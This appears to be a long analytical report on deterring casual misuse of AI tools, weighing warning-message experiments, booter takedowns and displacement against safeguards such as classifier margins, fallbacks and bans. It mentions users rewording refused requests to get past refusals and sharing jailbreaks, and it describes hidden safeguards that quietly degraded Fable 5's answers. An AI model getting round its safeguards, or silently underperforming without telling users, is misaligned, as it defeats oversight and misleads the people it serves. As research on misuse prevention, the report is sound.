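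A consent rule also doesn't cover videos of invented people. Indicator describes a viral Sora video in which an invented British member of parliament asked why Israel's prime minister could not be captured, as Venezuela's president had just been. The video didn't use a real politician's likeness, so any harm it did came from misleading viewers, which is much harder to count than images of undressed women.

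Fake nude images of classmates involve far fewer people than Grok's images did, but the victims have to see the perpetrators at school. The American child-protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a report published in March 2025. About one in eight knew someone who had been the target of a fake nude, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. Only 2% admitted making one of somebody else, and most of them had learned about the tools from app stores, search engines or social media.

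Two per cent of 1,200 is about 24 people, too few to tell us much about who they are. Some makers will also have failed to report what they did. Still, victims plausibly outnumber makers, because one boy with an app can target several girls in an afternoon. An average of harm per user would not show that a small number of users can each harm several people.

Misuse that takes little effort can also do serious harm. *BODYBENCH* (2026), a paper on protecting photos from this kind of editing, cites an Associated Press report about a girl whose schoolmates shared AI-made nudes of her. The school expelled her after a fight.

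Easier tools seem to have made more ordinary people targets. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined 16,876 requests on a 4chan board where people ask others to make fake nudes, and about three quarters were for people who weren't celebrities. Technical barriers once made celebrities the most accessible targets, and the study attributes the shift partly to the lowering of those barriers and partly to the board's format, which lets users ask for someone from their own social circle. These users are not necessarily casual, since some return often, but they no longer need any skill.

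### When curiosity harms nobody

Most use of the same feature on X was innocent. In *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people call on the chatbot in conversations, most users wanted context or to check a claim. Jokes and playful requests made up 9.9% of the prompts. More than three quarters of users had prompted Grok only once, and 1.46% had done so five or more times.

Forbidden outputs often harm nobody, as when performers had Grok undress their own pictures. The number of people who get past a safeguard is therefore a poor measure of harm unless someone also estimates how often a success hurts anyone. Getting a chatbot to swear in a private conversation almost never does, but getting an image tool to undress strangers in public posts usually does.

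For weapons and major cyberattacks, the number of curious users hardly matters by itself. Millions of people could idly ask how to make a nerve agent without any of them buying a chemical, while one competent group that does buy the chemicals could kill a great many people. Curious users may still find and share a jailbreak that such a group uses.

### An illustrative sum

A simple sum makes the comparison clearer. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a system has ten million users, 5% of them try to misuse it casually, 20% of those succeed, and each success does one unit of harm. Suppose also that there are 100 determined users, 80% of whom succeed, and that each success does 1,000 units of harm. The total is

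$$\underbrace{10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 1}_{100{,}000\ \text{(casual)}} + \underbrace{100 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}000}_{80{,}000\ \text{(determined)}} = 180{,}000$$

Now the developer adds a small obstacle that stops 90% of casual attempts and no determined ones. Casual harm falls to 10,000, determined harm stays at 80,000, and the total halves to 90,000. A developer that planned only for the 100 determined users would have missed the casual users, who caused more than half of the original harm.

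The result depends heavily on how much harm a determined success does.

| Harm per determined success | Total without the obstacle | Total with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 108,000 | 18,000 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 180,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 900,000 | 810,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 80,100,000 | 80,010,000 | 0.1% |

The obstacle prevents 90,000 units of harm in every row, including the last, where this barely changes the total. An obstacle that takes little money or effort to add is worthwhile even if determined users do nearly all the damage, as long as it doesn't take money or attention away from stopping them.

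If the developer can adopt only one measure, the better choice depends on how much harm each determined user's success causes. Suppose the alternative to the small obstacle is a safeguard that halves the determined users' success rate, from 80% to 40%. At 1,000 units of harm per success, the safeguard prevents 40,000 units, less than half as much as the small obstacle. At 10,000 units per success, it prevents 400,000. The two measures prevent the same amount of harm at 2,250 units per success. Companies whose frameworks cover only catastrophic harm are dealing with far more harm per success than that, so it makes sense for those frameworks to concentrate on determined attackers. Misuse of Grok's image tool probably caused far less harm per success than the break-even level.

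The severity of casual misuse matters just as much. If only one casual success in a hundred hurts anybody, casual harm in the original calculation drops from 100,000 to 1,000, and the obstacle reduces total harm by only about 1%. Most jailbreaks of text chatbots may be like this. The same obstacle could therefore be very valuable on an image tool but nearly useless on a chatbot that people are trying to make swear.

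An 80% success rate is also far too high for something like a biological weapon. If 100 people tried each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and each success caused ten million units of harm, the expected harm would be one million units a year, ten times the casual harm. But in nine years out of ten, nobody would succeed and the developer would see only the casual harm. If it judged by past incidents alone, it would conclude that determined users hardly mattered.

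The sum wrongly treats the two groups as separate. If the obstacle also kept casual users from spreading a jailbreak, and this lowered the determined users' success rate from 80% to 70%, it would prevent another 10,000 units at the original severity. But the obstacle could also increase harm by irritating a few casual users into becoming determined ones. At 1,000 units per success and an 80% success rate, 113 such users would be enough to cancel the entire benefit.

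Adding these harms together is also uncomfortable because it treats the humiliation of a thousand women as equivalent to one much graver injury, and some people would reject that equivalence whatever the numbers. They could still use the first half of the sum, which needs only a count of victims and an estimate of how many an obstacle would spare. The 90% estimate most needs evidence, and Grok's figures can't provide it, because daily counts are missing and the website was open.

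## Do small obstacles stop casual rule-breakers or only move them?

In experiments outside AI, small obstacles have stopped far fewer than 90% of casual rule-breakers. The clearest results are reductions of 6% to 37%, and some warnings changed only how long people carried on or whether they accepted an offer of help. Several of the experiments studied people looking for sexual images of children, which is far more serious than making a chatbot swear. But the researchers recorded people's behaviour directly, unlike the British survey of chatbot users, which relied on memory.

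### Warnings before and after entry

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used a decoy website to test warnings. They randomly divided the 528 people who tried to enter the site into three groups. One group went straight to the landing page. Another first saw a text warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and the third saw the same text with an animation. Of those who saw no warning, 60% then tried to go in, compared with 43% of those who saw the text alone and 38% of those who saw it with the animation.

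The text warning therefore cut attempts by 28% and the animated one by 37%, although the difference between them is probably small enough to be due to chance. About two in five people who saw a warning went ahead anyway. Two in five of the unwarned group also turned back, so counting every departure after a warning as a success would greatly exaggerate its effect. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime-prevention programmes, rates warnings of this kind as effective. But the experiment covers a single click on a single site, and the people who turned back may have gone somewhere else.

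The wording of a warning may matter less than one would expect. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, tested several warnings on 419 people looking for a decoy site that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for child abuse material. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) describes a similar experiment with 474 young men. Summarising this line of research in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) report that people turned back significantly more often after legal warnings, particularly ones that mentioned tracing or the police, and that messages offering confidential therapy did about as well. If an offer of help works as well as a threat, part of the effect may come from the interruption itself.

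Warnings seem to do less once someone has broken in. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), David Maimon and colleagues set up computers for intruders to attack, and some of the computers displayed a warning banner after a break-in. One experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 break-ins, and another used 502 and recorded 3,768. The banner shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or break in less often. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with a lot of bandwidth, which are presumably more useful to an intruder.

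Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders carry on but limit what they do to lower the risk. In a follow-up study, *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) found that a surveillance banner made intruders less likely to type any commands during longer first visits. They call the support for deterrence "modest". By analogy, a warning might lead a user who has already got past a chatbot's safeguards to ask for less.

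### Warnings in search results

Search companies have tested warnings on far more people. In February 2021 Pornhub began showing a warning to people in the UK whose searches suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot that directs people to a confidential helpline. reThink chooses its replies from a fixed list rather than generating text.

In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues examined 2.18 million sessions in which somebody had triggered at least one warning. Almost 82% of these sessions contained only one warning, and the researchers call them the "desist" group. Pornhub supplied no data from before the first warning, so nobody knows how many of these people would have stopped after one search without a warning. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite the figure as 82% of 2.8 million *users*, but the 82% is a share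 of sessions, and a person who browses in private mode may start a new session with every visit.

Pornhub switched the chatbot off for most of July 2023, which allows a better comparison. In July 2021, with the warning alone, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The share was 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot ran alongside the warning, and 0.088% in July 2023, with the chatbot off. These searches were therefore about 9% more common without the chatbot than with it a year earlier. But Pornhub had also reworded the warning twice in the weeks before, and these searches were falling over the whole period, perhaps for other reasons.

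Scanlan and colleagues count 5,637 sessions in which people ignored the warnings, about a quarter of one percent of sessions with a warning, though they also give the share as 0.15%. In the sessions with the most warnings, people searched for little besides material that triggered them. The chatbot offering help appeared 2.8 million times but led to only 490 visits to the helpline's website.

Google has shown a warning above the results of such searches since 2013, and replaced it in several countries in February 2025. The old version mostly told people how to report illegal material. The new one emphasised the consequences of looking for it and offered help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared nine countries that got the new version with five that had no warning at any point. They measured the share of sessions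 in which somebody made another such search after the first. If $T$ is that share in the nine countries and $C$ the share in the other five, the estimated effect is

$$(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

which removes any change that happened in both groups. The result was a drop of 3.8 percentage points, or 5.6 when they compared only European countries. In 0.73% of sessions, somebody clicked on an offer of help.

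This measures the gain from a better warning over a worse one, so the effect of having any warning could be larger. The method also assumes that the two groups of countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Umbach and colleagues had only about three weeks of earlier data to check this. A third comparison, between languages within the same countries, failed that check, so they dropped it. Most of the Google staff named on the paper were also evaluating their own company's product.

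Ó Ciardha and colleagues ran an experiment on Ahmia, a search engine for Tor, the network that hides its users' locations. Ahmia returns no results for banned searches, only a warning with a link to a self-help programme. In September 2025 it introduced a redesigned warning page with nine different messages. Over the next 70 days, 15.7% of warnings led to a click on a link to help, up from 8.7% over the previous 70 days. Part of the rise came from the new layout, because even a neutral message drew more clicks than the old page. On days when Ahmia assigned the messages at random, a message about harm to children drew the most clicks.

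The number of banned searches did not detectably change. The odds that a search would trigger a warning were 8% lower after the redesign, but the margin of error ran from 25% lower to 13% higher. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that earlier measures had already removed most of the people a warning could deter, since banned searches fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024 while Ahmia's total traffic doubled. That is plausible, but banned searches could also have fallen because people learned that Ahmia doesn't supply this material and searched elsewhere.

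### A pause before a rude reply

Twitter's test involved behaviour much closer to that of curious users, and it had a proper control group. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment in early 2021 on 219,052 people who had drafted an offensive reply. Half of them saw a prompt when they pressed send, and the other half did not. The prompt displayed their text and asked whether they wanted to review it, with options to edit it, delete it or send it unchanged.

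People in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, compared with 6.20 in the other group, a reduction of 6.4%. They did not send fewer replies overall. They also did not delete fewer tweets afterwards, although Katsaros and colleagues had expected the pause to stop people from posting some tweets they would regret.

After seeing the prompt, people sent 69% of the replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of the edits, 37% made the reply less offensive, 3% made it worse, and 60% made no difference, often because people had only replaced some letters of a swear word with asterisks. So the prompt led people to cancel or tone down about 17% of the replies it interrupted.

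The total fell by much less than 17%, partly because most offensive replies did not get a prompt. People in the control group sent about six offensive replies each, only about two of which would have qualified for a prompt, and Twitter showed each person at most two prompts a day. Prompts also became less effective as people got used to them. People cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one.

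People who went on to see five or more prompts responded to their first about as often as people who saw only one, although Katsaros and colleagues had expected habitual offenders to ignore it. Counting how often users misbehave is therefore a doubtful way to separate opportunistic users from determined ones, because someone can be rude every day and still be easy to interrupt.

### Adverts for people looking for an attack

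Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and the customer needs almost no skill. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions teenagers who disrupted online school exams and players who knocked their opponents out of games. Many customers wrongly think using a booter is legal. UK police believe many customers are minors and prefer to deter them rather than prosecute.

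From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that the attacks are illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compares the number of attacks on the UK and the US, with both set at 100 in June 2016. Both were growing during 2017, with a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. While the adverts ran, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1, which is almost flat.

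That is an impressive result for a campaign that, according to Vu and colleagues, cost a few thousand pounds. But the adverts only stopped attacks from increasing, and Vu and colleagues report that the effect vanished soon after the campaign ended. Similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. The study also counted attacks by the victim's location, assuming that most attackers target people in their own country. Only days before the adverts began, a British court had sentenced a 19-year-old for offences connected with a large booter. Collier and colleagues estimate that the sentencing reduced attacks on the UK for three weeks, so it probably doesn't explain a six-month plateau, but a comparison of two countries can't rule out every other cause.

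### How much of this applies to a private chat?

In the invented example of casual and determined users, an obstacle that stopped 90% of casual attempts halved the total harm of 180,000 units. An obstacle as effective as the decoy site's text warning would reduce the total by only 16%, to 152,000. With Twitter's 6.4%, the total would fall by less than 4%. These figures are reasonable guesses for a warning that users can dismiss, as they could on the decoy site and Twitter with one more click. They may be too pessimistic for an AI safety classifier, which withholds the answer.

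In most of these experiments, people saw the warning in the seconds before they acted. An AI company can easily show a warning at the same point, since every request reaches its system before the user gets an answer. The adverts reached people earlier, while they were still looking for a service. An AI company has less control at that stage because people may look for a jailbreak on somebody else's website.

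People also had some reason to think somebody had noticed them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that threats of tracing are less credible on Tor, where users know they are hard to identify. A chatbot user who has logged in and paid by card is much easier to identify than a visitor to a decoy website, but may feel more alone in a private conversation. Twitter's prompt contained no threat, so a threat isn't essential, but the reply was about to appear in public under the writer's account. Someone typing only to a machine has less reason to feel embarrassed.

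The warnings also left people with an acceptable alternative. On Pornhub, people whose first action triggered a warning made 80% fewer searches than others who were warned, but they watched about as many videos, so they mostly seem to have settled for legal material. On Twitter, people could rewrite the reply. A chatbot could offer a harmless version of what somebody asked for, such as a murder scene without a working poison.

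Chatbots differ most from search engines in what happens when someone tries again. Rewording a refused request to a chatbot sometimes gets the answer, whereas rewording a banned search on Ahmia gets another warning, or results from which Ahmia has tried to remove the illegal sites. The nearest equivalent is probably the asterisks on Twitter, where people used the chance to reconsider to disguise what they had written. If a second attempt often succeeds, users may learn to treat refusals as negotiable, and we can't tell from these experiments how long that lesson lasts.

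Someone who looks for child abuse material risks prison and the loss of their family, while someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing risks very little, so the search warnings should be more frightening than any warning an AI company can display. But curious users usually want the output much less, so it may take less to put them off. We can't tell from these experiments which difference matters more.

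### Displacement and its opposite

A person who stops searching on Google may simply open another search engine. Umbach and colleagues admit that in their data, someone who gave up looks the same as someone who closed Google and opened Tor. Switching to Tor would be *displacement*, a term that also covers changes of time, target or method. Criminologists call the opposite *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also falls in places the measure did not cover, perhaps because offenders don't know where the measure applies.

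*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. These contained 574 separate checks for either displacement, where crime moves instead of stopping, or diffusion, where crime also falls beyond the intended target. There were signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and of diffusion in 27%. When crime did move, less moved on average than was prevented.

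The 26% is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, not the share of blocked crimes that happened elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each piece of evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. The 102 evaluations came from a collection of more than 200, so about half of the original researchers had not looked for displacement in a usable way.

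Researchers who study a few streets might miss crime that moves across town. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 studies in medium-sized and large areas, still found that displacement was not common. The main difficulty in applying these reviews to AI is that they mostly concern physical places. A chatbot user can switch to another service in a new tab, which takes less effort than a car thief's walk from a locked car park to the next one.

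There is some evidence of diffusion online. People who had seen Twitter's prompt later wrote fewer replies that would have triggered it. The number who wrote a second such reply was 4.3% lower than in the control group, and the number who wrote a fifth was 12.9% lower. Strangers' answers to the prompted replies were also slightly less offensive. Similarly, a user who gets a warning from one chatbot might assume that competing chatbots are monitored too, at least until a friend tells them otherwise.

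For a developer, the question is how much harm is left after some people have moved. Suppose that an obstacle blocks $B$ attempts, that a share $s$ of them succeed somewhere else, and that each success there does $h$ times as much harm as it would have done on the original system. The harm prevented, measured in original successes, is

$$B\,(1 - s\,h)$$

If an obstacle blocks 1,000 attempts that would have succeeded, and a quarter of them succeed elsewhere with the same result, it still prevents the harm of 750 attempts. If all of them succeed elsewhere but each does half as much harm, it prevents the equivalent of 500. The obstacle has no net benefit if $s\,h$ is 1, where $s$ is the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere and $h$ is the harm each does relative to the original. Above 1, it increases total harm, which could happen if a quarter of the users ended up with a tool that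 did more than four times as much harm. Displacement can also reduce harm, as it may have if users moved from public threads on X to Grok's more private website.

### Is blocking pointless if another tool will answer?

Many people think that $s$ is close to 1 for AI because users can turn to open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained weights so that anybody can download them and run them on their own computer. No company can then add a classifier, read the logs or close the account. If such a model will write what a guarded chatbot refuses to write, the refusal irritates the customer without protecting anyone. It may even do harm by sending the user from a service that keeps records to one that keeps none. Anthropic used a related argument in its own defence when it said weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5.

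The reply is that casual users seldom bother to work around an obstacle. Some of the best evidence comes from the market for booters. When PayPal closed the accounts of these services, only 11% of the customers who had paid one large booter through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Paying in Bitcoin isn't very hard, but it takes longer than ten minutes the first time. Some of the other 89% may have switched to a different booter, so the figure doesn't show how many people stopped attacking.

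A larger test came in December 2022, when the FBI and its partners seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters and replaced the sites with a police notice. About half of the booters came back under new addresses, typically within a day. Most of the new addresses were nearly identical to the old ones, and the operators announced them to customers on Telegram. Even so, the revived sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals had, so most customers apparently did not take the small step of finding the new address.

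Vu and colleagues also logged who arrived at the seized sites. Of 653,107 internet addresses, 75% visited only one site. The logs cover only the seized sites and a few decoys that the police had set up, so they don't show whether most customers gave up after one failure. If someone went from a police notice to a booter that was still working, the logs would have missed the second visit.

The number of attacks fell by 20–40% after the seizures but recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often fall around Christmas, so the seizures may not have caused the whole drop. After another 13 seizures in May 2023, every booter returned and attacks barely changed. Vu and colleagues could not establish who was behind the recovery. New booters may have picked up the old customers, or a few heavy users may have been responsible for most of the attacks all along. In either case, attacks recovered while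 visits to the revived sites stayed low, so an AI company that counted only the users it had deterred could badly overestimate the harm it had prevented.

An earlier operation shows displacement more directly. In December 2018 the FBI took down two of the three largest booters. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks, and the remaining large booter ended up with around 60% of the market as it recovered. Many customers had evidently moved to it, but the move took them weeks or months, and some attacks that would have happened during that time did not.

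AI users have several places to go, and the costs of getting there are quite different.

| Where a blocked user can go | What switching costs | What still limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A rival chatbot | A minute or two, and perhaps a new account | The rival's own safeguards |
| An app sold for the purpose | Finding it, usually paying, and trusting the seller | Pressure from app stores, payment companies and the law |
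| An open-weight model | A good enough computer and some technical knowledge | Any refusals that its training has left in place |

Switching to a rival chatbot is so easy that the evidence from booters hardly applies. If one company's chatbot refuses to write cruel jokes about a teacher and its competitors' chatbots will write them, users will mostly get the jokes elsewhere. Refusals work much better when most large companies block the same thing, because the user then has to try several systems and may well lose interest. So the value of one company's safeguard depends on what its competitors do, which the company can observe but can't control.

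Even a small obstacle can deter many people. Apps for digitally undressing people were on sale well before Grok's users began making such pictures for free. If everyone who wanted the pictures had been willing to find and pay for an app, a free tool would have drawn customers from the apps without adding nearly so many images. Price and effort can't explain the whole surge, however.

Open-weight models are the hardest for a beginner to use. The "Educators" on 4chan teach people how to use them, which suggests that not everyone finds it easy. But the skill required can drop quickly. Once a skilled person has set up a model behind a simple website, using it takes no more skill than using any chatbot.

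The argument from open-weight models is therefore strongest against safeguards meant for determined users. Someone willing to spend six months on a project will not mind spending a weekend installing a model, and a guarded system denies that person only what it does better than the best model they can download. A teenager who wants to amuse a group chat this evening may not spend the weekend, even if the downloaded model would work just as well.

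## How should a launch be designed for opportunistic misuse?

Criminologists applied situational crime prevention to AI soon after ChatGPT appeared, starting with students who cheat. *Linking artificial intelligence facilitated academic misconduct to existing prevention frameworks* (Birks and Clare, 2023) proposes measures from all five of Cornish and Clarke's families of techniques. For example, a university could compare each student's supervised and unsupervised marks and ask those with a large gap to defend their work in person. It could also keep every essay and check them with better detectors in later years, as the International Olympic Committee stores athletes' samples for retesting. Students who knew about the archive would worry about losing their degrees long after graduating. Birks and Clare did not test these ideas, and they would treat a detector's result only as a reason to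 investigate, since one detector had apparently attributed the US Constitution to an AI.

Johnson (2024), in *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, criticizes academics, police and governments for mostly reacting to new kinds of crime after they appear, and considers how to anticipate them, including crimes that involve AI. A company about to launch an AI product is better placed than the police to anticipate such crimes, because it decides what the product will do.

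*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests whether a note about a human auditor makes AI models take fewer shortcuts. It concerns possible misconduct by the model itself, which is a different problem from people misusing a model. Most of the evidence on measures aimed at the public comes from developers' own documents, which describe safeguards in detail but rarely report how users respond to them.

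### Raising the effort

A classifier typically scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score above which to block it. A lower cut-off creates a safety margin. Rewording a dangerous request may lower its score only slightly, which is enough to get it past a cut-off just below its original score but not one much lower. A wide margin should therefore work well against people who give up after two or three phrasings.

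Anthropic took this to an extreme with biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, described harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In August, the new version reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

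Starting with strict settings and loosening them later makes sense for curious users. These users are probably most numerous just after a launch, when many people are posting screenshots of the product, so strict settings prevent the most misuse then. xAI did the opposite with Grok's image tool and had to take a feature away from people who had got used to it. The drawback of starting strict is that legitimate users also form their first impressions under those settings.

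Improving the classifier can allow a wider margin without more false positives. Anthropic chose a wider margin for its later model Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

Developers can leave a risky capability off by default and turn it on only for people they have vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue, an access level for people who defend computer systems. Individuals have to verify their identity and turn on extra account security. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks to write a demonstration exploit under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks like those companies commission on their own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

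So an ordinary user can't get most of this capability by asking, and the official way to get it is an application form, which someone who is idly curious is unlikely to fill in. But these results come from test tasks and measure only how strong the obstacle is. OpenAI doesn't report how many people gave up or how many looked for a jailbreak instead. For evidence of how users respond, the case still rests on analogy with the experiments on warnings and the market for booters.

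OpenAI's general approach to biological weapons is to create friction through "refusals, blocks, and bans". It worries less about a single answer getting through because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This reasoning is sound for a weapon but fails for a fake nude, where one successful request is enough to cause the harm. A team should therefore ask how many successes a harm requires before deciding how strong its safeguards must be.

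### Raising the risk

A user whose account holds years of conversations and a paid subscription has something to lose. When its monitoring flags an account, OpenAI says it may watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, withdraw the riskiest capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

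OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it considers high-risk. A person who keeps trying may therefore find later attempts harder than earlier ones. This would be useful because chatbot users can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request. However, if users don't notice the stricter boundary, it makes misuse take more effort but doesn't deter them from trying.

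Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), more than 16 times as many.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 42,000 |
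| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

We can learn almost nothing about curious users from these figures. The 2026 total includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country, and one person can open many accounts. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the banned users it had warned first or how many came back. A perfect deterrent would lead to no bans, so a large number could mean that enforcement is vigorous or that it isn't deterring people.

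The appeals show that at least 42,000 of the 2026 bans were wrong by Anthropic's own judgement, and some people with a good case will not have appealed.

Deterrence also depends on people knowing about the risk. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites research finding that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. A short notice that the company has recorded a blocked request and linked it to the account might therefore deter more people than a rare ban that nobody hears about. This is an inference from evidence on search engines and decoy websites, since no developer seems to have published a test of such a notice on a chatbot.

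Payment can also make a user easier to identify. PBS reported that xAI said it had limited Grok's image tools to subscribers so that it could hold abusers accountable. The number of images fell steeply afterwards, but the paywall also made the tool more expensive and less convenient, so the fall can't be credited to fear of being identified.

### Reducing the reward

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead, which is called a fallback. The user gets an ordinary answer rather than the forbidden one they hoped for, so they have less to argue with and little reason to share a screenshot.

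Independent testers ran into the fallback by accident. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of how well AI agents complete tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. When the safeguards handed tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, close to the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 scored on the exam by itself. The two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the fallback seems to remove most of the stronger model's advantage. The testers weren't attacking anything, so these figures also measure how much performance honest users lose when the fallback is triggered.

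Falling back to a weaker model reduces the reward for misuse only when the harm depends on the stronger model's abilities, so it makes sense for requests to find software vulnerabilities. But a weaker model can write a cruel poem about a teacher almost as well as a strong one, and a fairly old image model can make a fake nude of a classmate. For harms like these, the fallback model has to refuse the harmful part or offer a different picture.

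Fixing jailbreaks quickly works against people who copy them, because a published jailbreak can stop working before most people see it. After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic said it was setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to start on preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

There is fairly good evidence from AI deployments that repairs disable known jailbreaks. These repairs include the 2023 updates to ChatGPT and Anthropic's new classifier for the method Amazon found. It is unknown whether people then post or try fewer jailbreaks. Repairs also have side effects. Anthropic admitted that its new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A team that rushes out a broad repair after every viral post could annoy many programmers.

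### Reducing provocations

Developers can prevent some attempts to get past refusals by making fewer mistaken refusals. In the British survey, two thirds of the people who remembered a refusal had tried to get past one. If mistaken refusals lead to retries even half that often, eliminating them would prevent a large number of attempts.

Wrongful refusals can easily outnumber correct ones because dangerous requests are rare. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Suppose that one biology request in a thousand deserves a refusal. Out of a million requests, Astra would then correctly refuse 829 and wrongly refuse about 47,000, so more than 98% of refusals would be responses to harmless requests. The real share may be lower,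 because SecureBio's harmless questions were probably closer to the borderline than most people's, but a refusal still should not read like an accusation.

SecureBio's figures for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 66.2% and 99%. Astra therefore blocked more of the requests it should have, but also nearly five times as many harmless ones. OpenAI also found slightly more over-refusal in its own biology test, but across a broader set of topics it found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests and lectured people less.

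Giving a reason for a refusal might calm people down, but it also helps anyone who wants to get around it. Anthropic learned this with a safeguard it had kept hidden. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the Fable 5 system card about measures, hidden from users, that made the model less effective when people used it to develop advanced language models. In Wortley's terms, this was an extremely soft control.

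Fable 5's invisible safeguards provoked people once they read about them. A post by frb, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, quotes the company's announcement that requests caught by the safeguards would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives.

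Despite that trade-off, hiding a safeguard seems a poor way to handle opportunists. A hidden safeguard can't deter them or direct them to an acceptable alternative, and a user who gets a strangely bad answer may try again. The announcement contains no figures on retries before and after the change, which would have been the most useful evidence on whether a visible refusal with a reason provokes people or calms them. For now, the claim that giving reasons reduces retries rests on an analogy with Cornish and Clarke's family of measures for shops, taxi queues and other everyday places.

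### Removing excuses

Few AI products have used the reminders that Cornish and Clarke recommended for ordinary people with a conscience. *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (2024) found that the systems it covered gave little or no warning that a particular request might be misuse, and recommended that systems tell the user and explain why. Products have changed since then, but it is still easy for a company to make the mistake of putting its rules only in a usage policy, which almost nobody reads. Users can then say that they didn't know the rules.

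A rule shown at the moment of use has to be short and specific. "Only edit photos of people who would be happy to see the result" is harder to misunderstand than a link to a twelve-page policy. Birks and Clare similarly suggest that students declare that their work is their own just before submitting it. The closest large experiment is Twitter's prompt, which reduced offensive replies by 6.4%, and a team should expect a similarly modest effect.

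Another excuse is that there was no permitted way to test the system. Anthropic takes reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, a website where security researchers report flaws to companies. Programmes that pay for such reports, called bug bounties, give skilled people a reason to tell the company about a jailbreak rather than the public, which keeps it away from people who would copy it.

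A bounty does little directly for curious users. Anthropic doesn't want reports from people who have made a chatbot swear, since its severity scale for jailbreaks covers only cybersecurity. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations special access to Astra, which is even less relevant to curious users.

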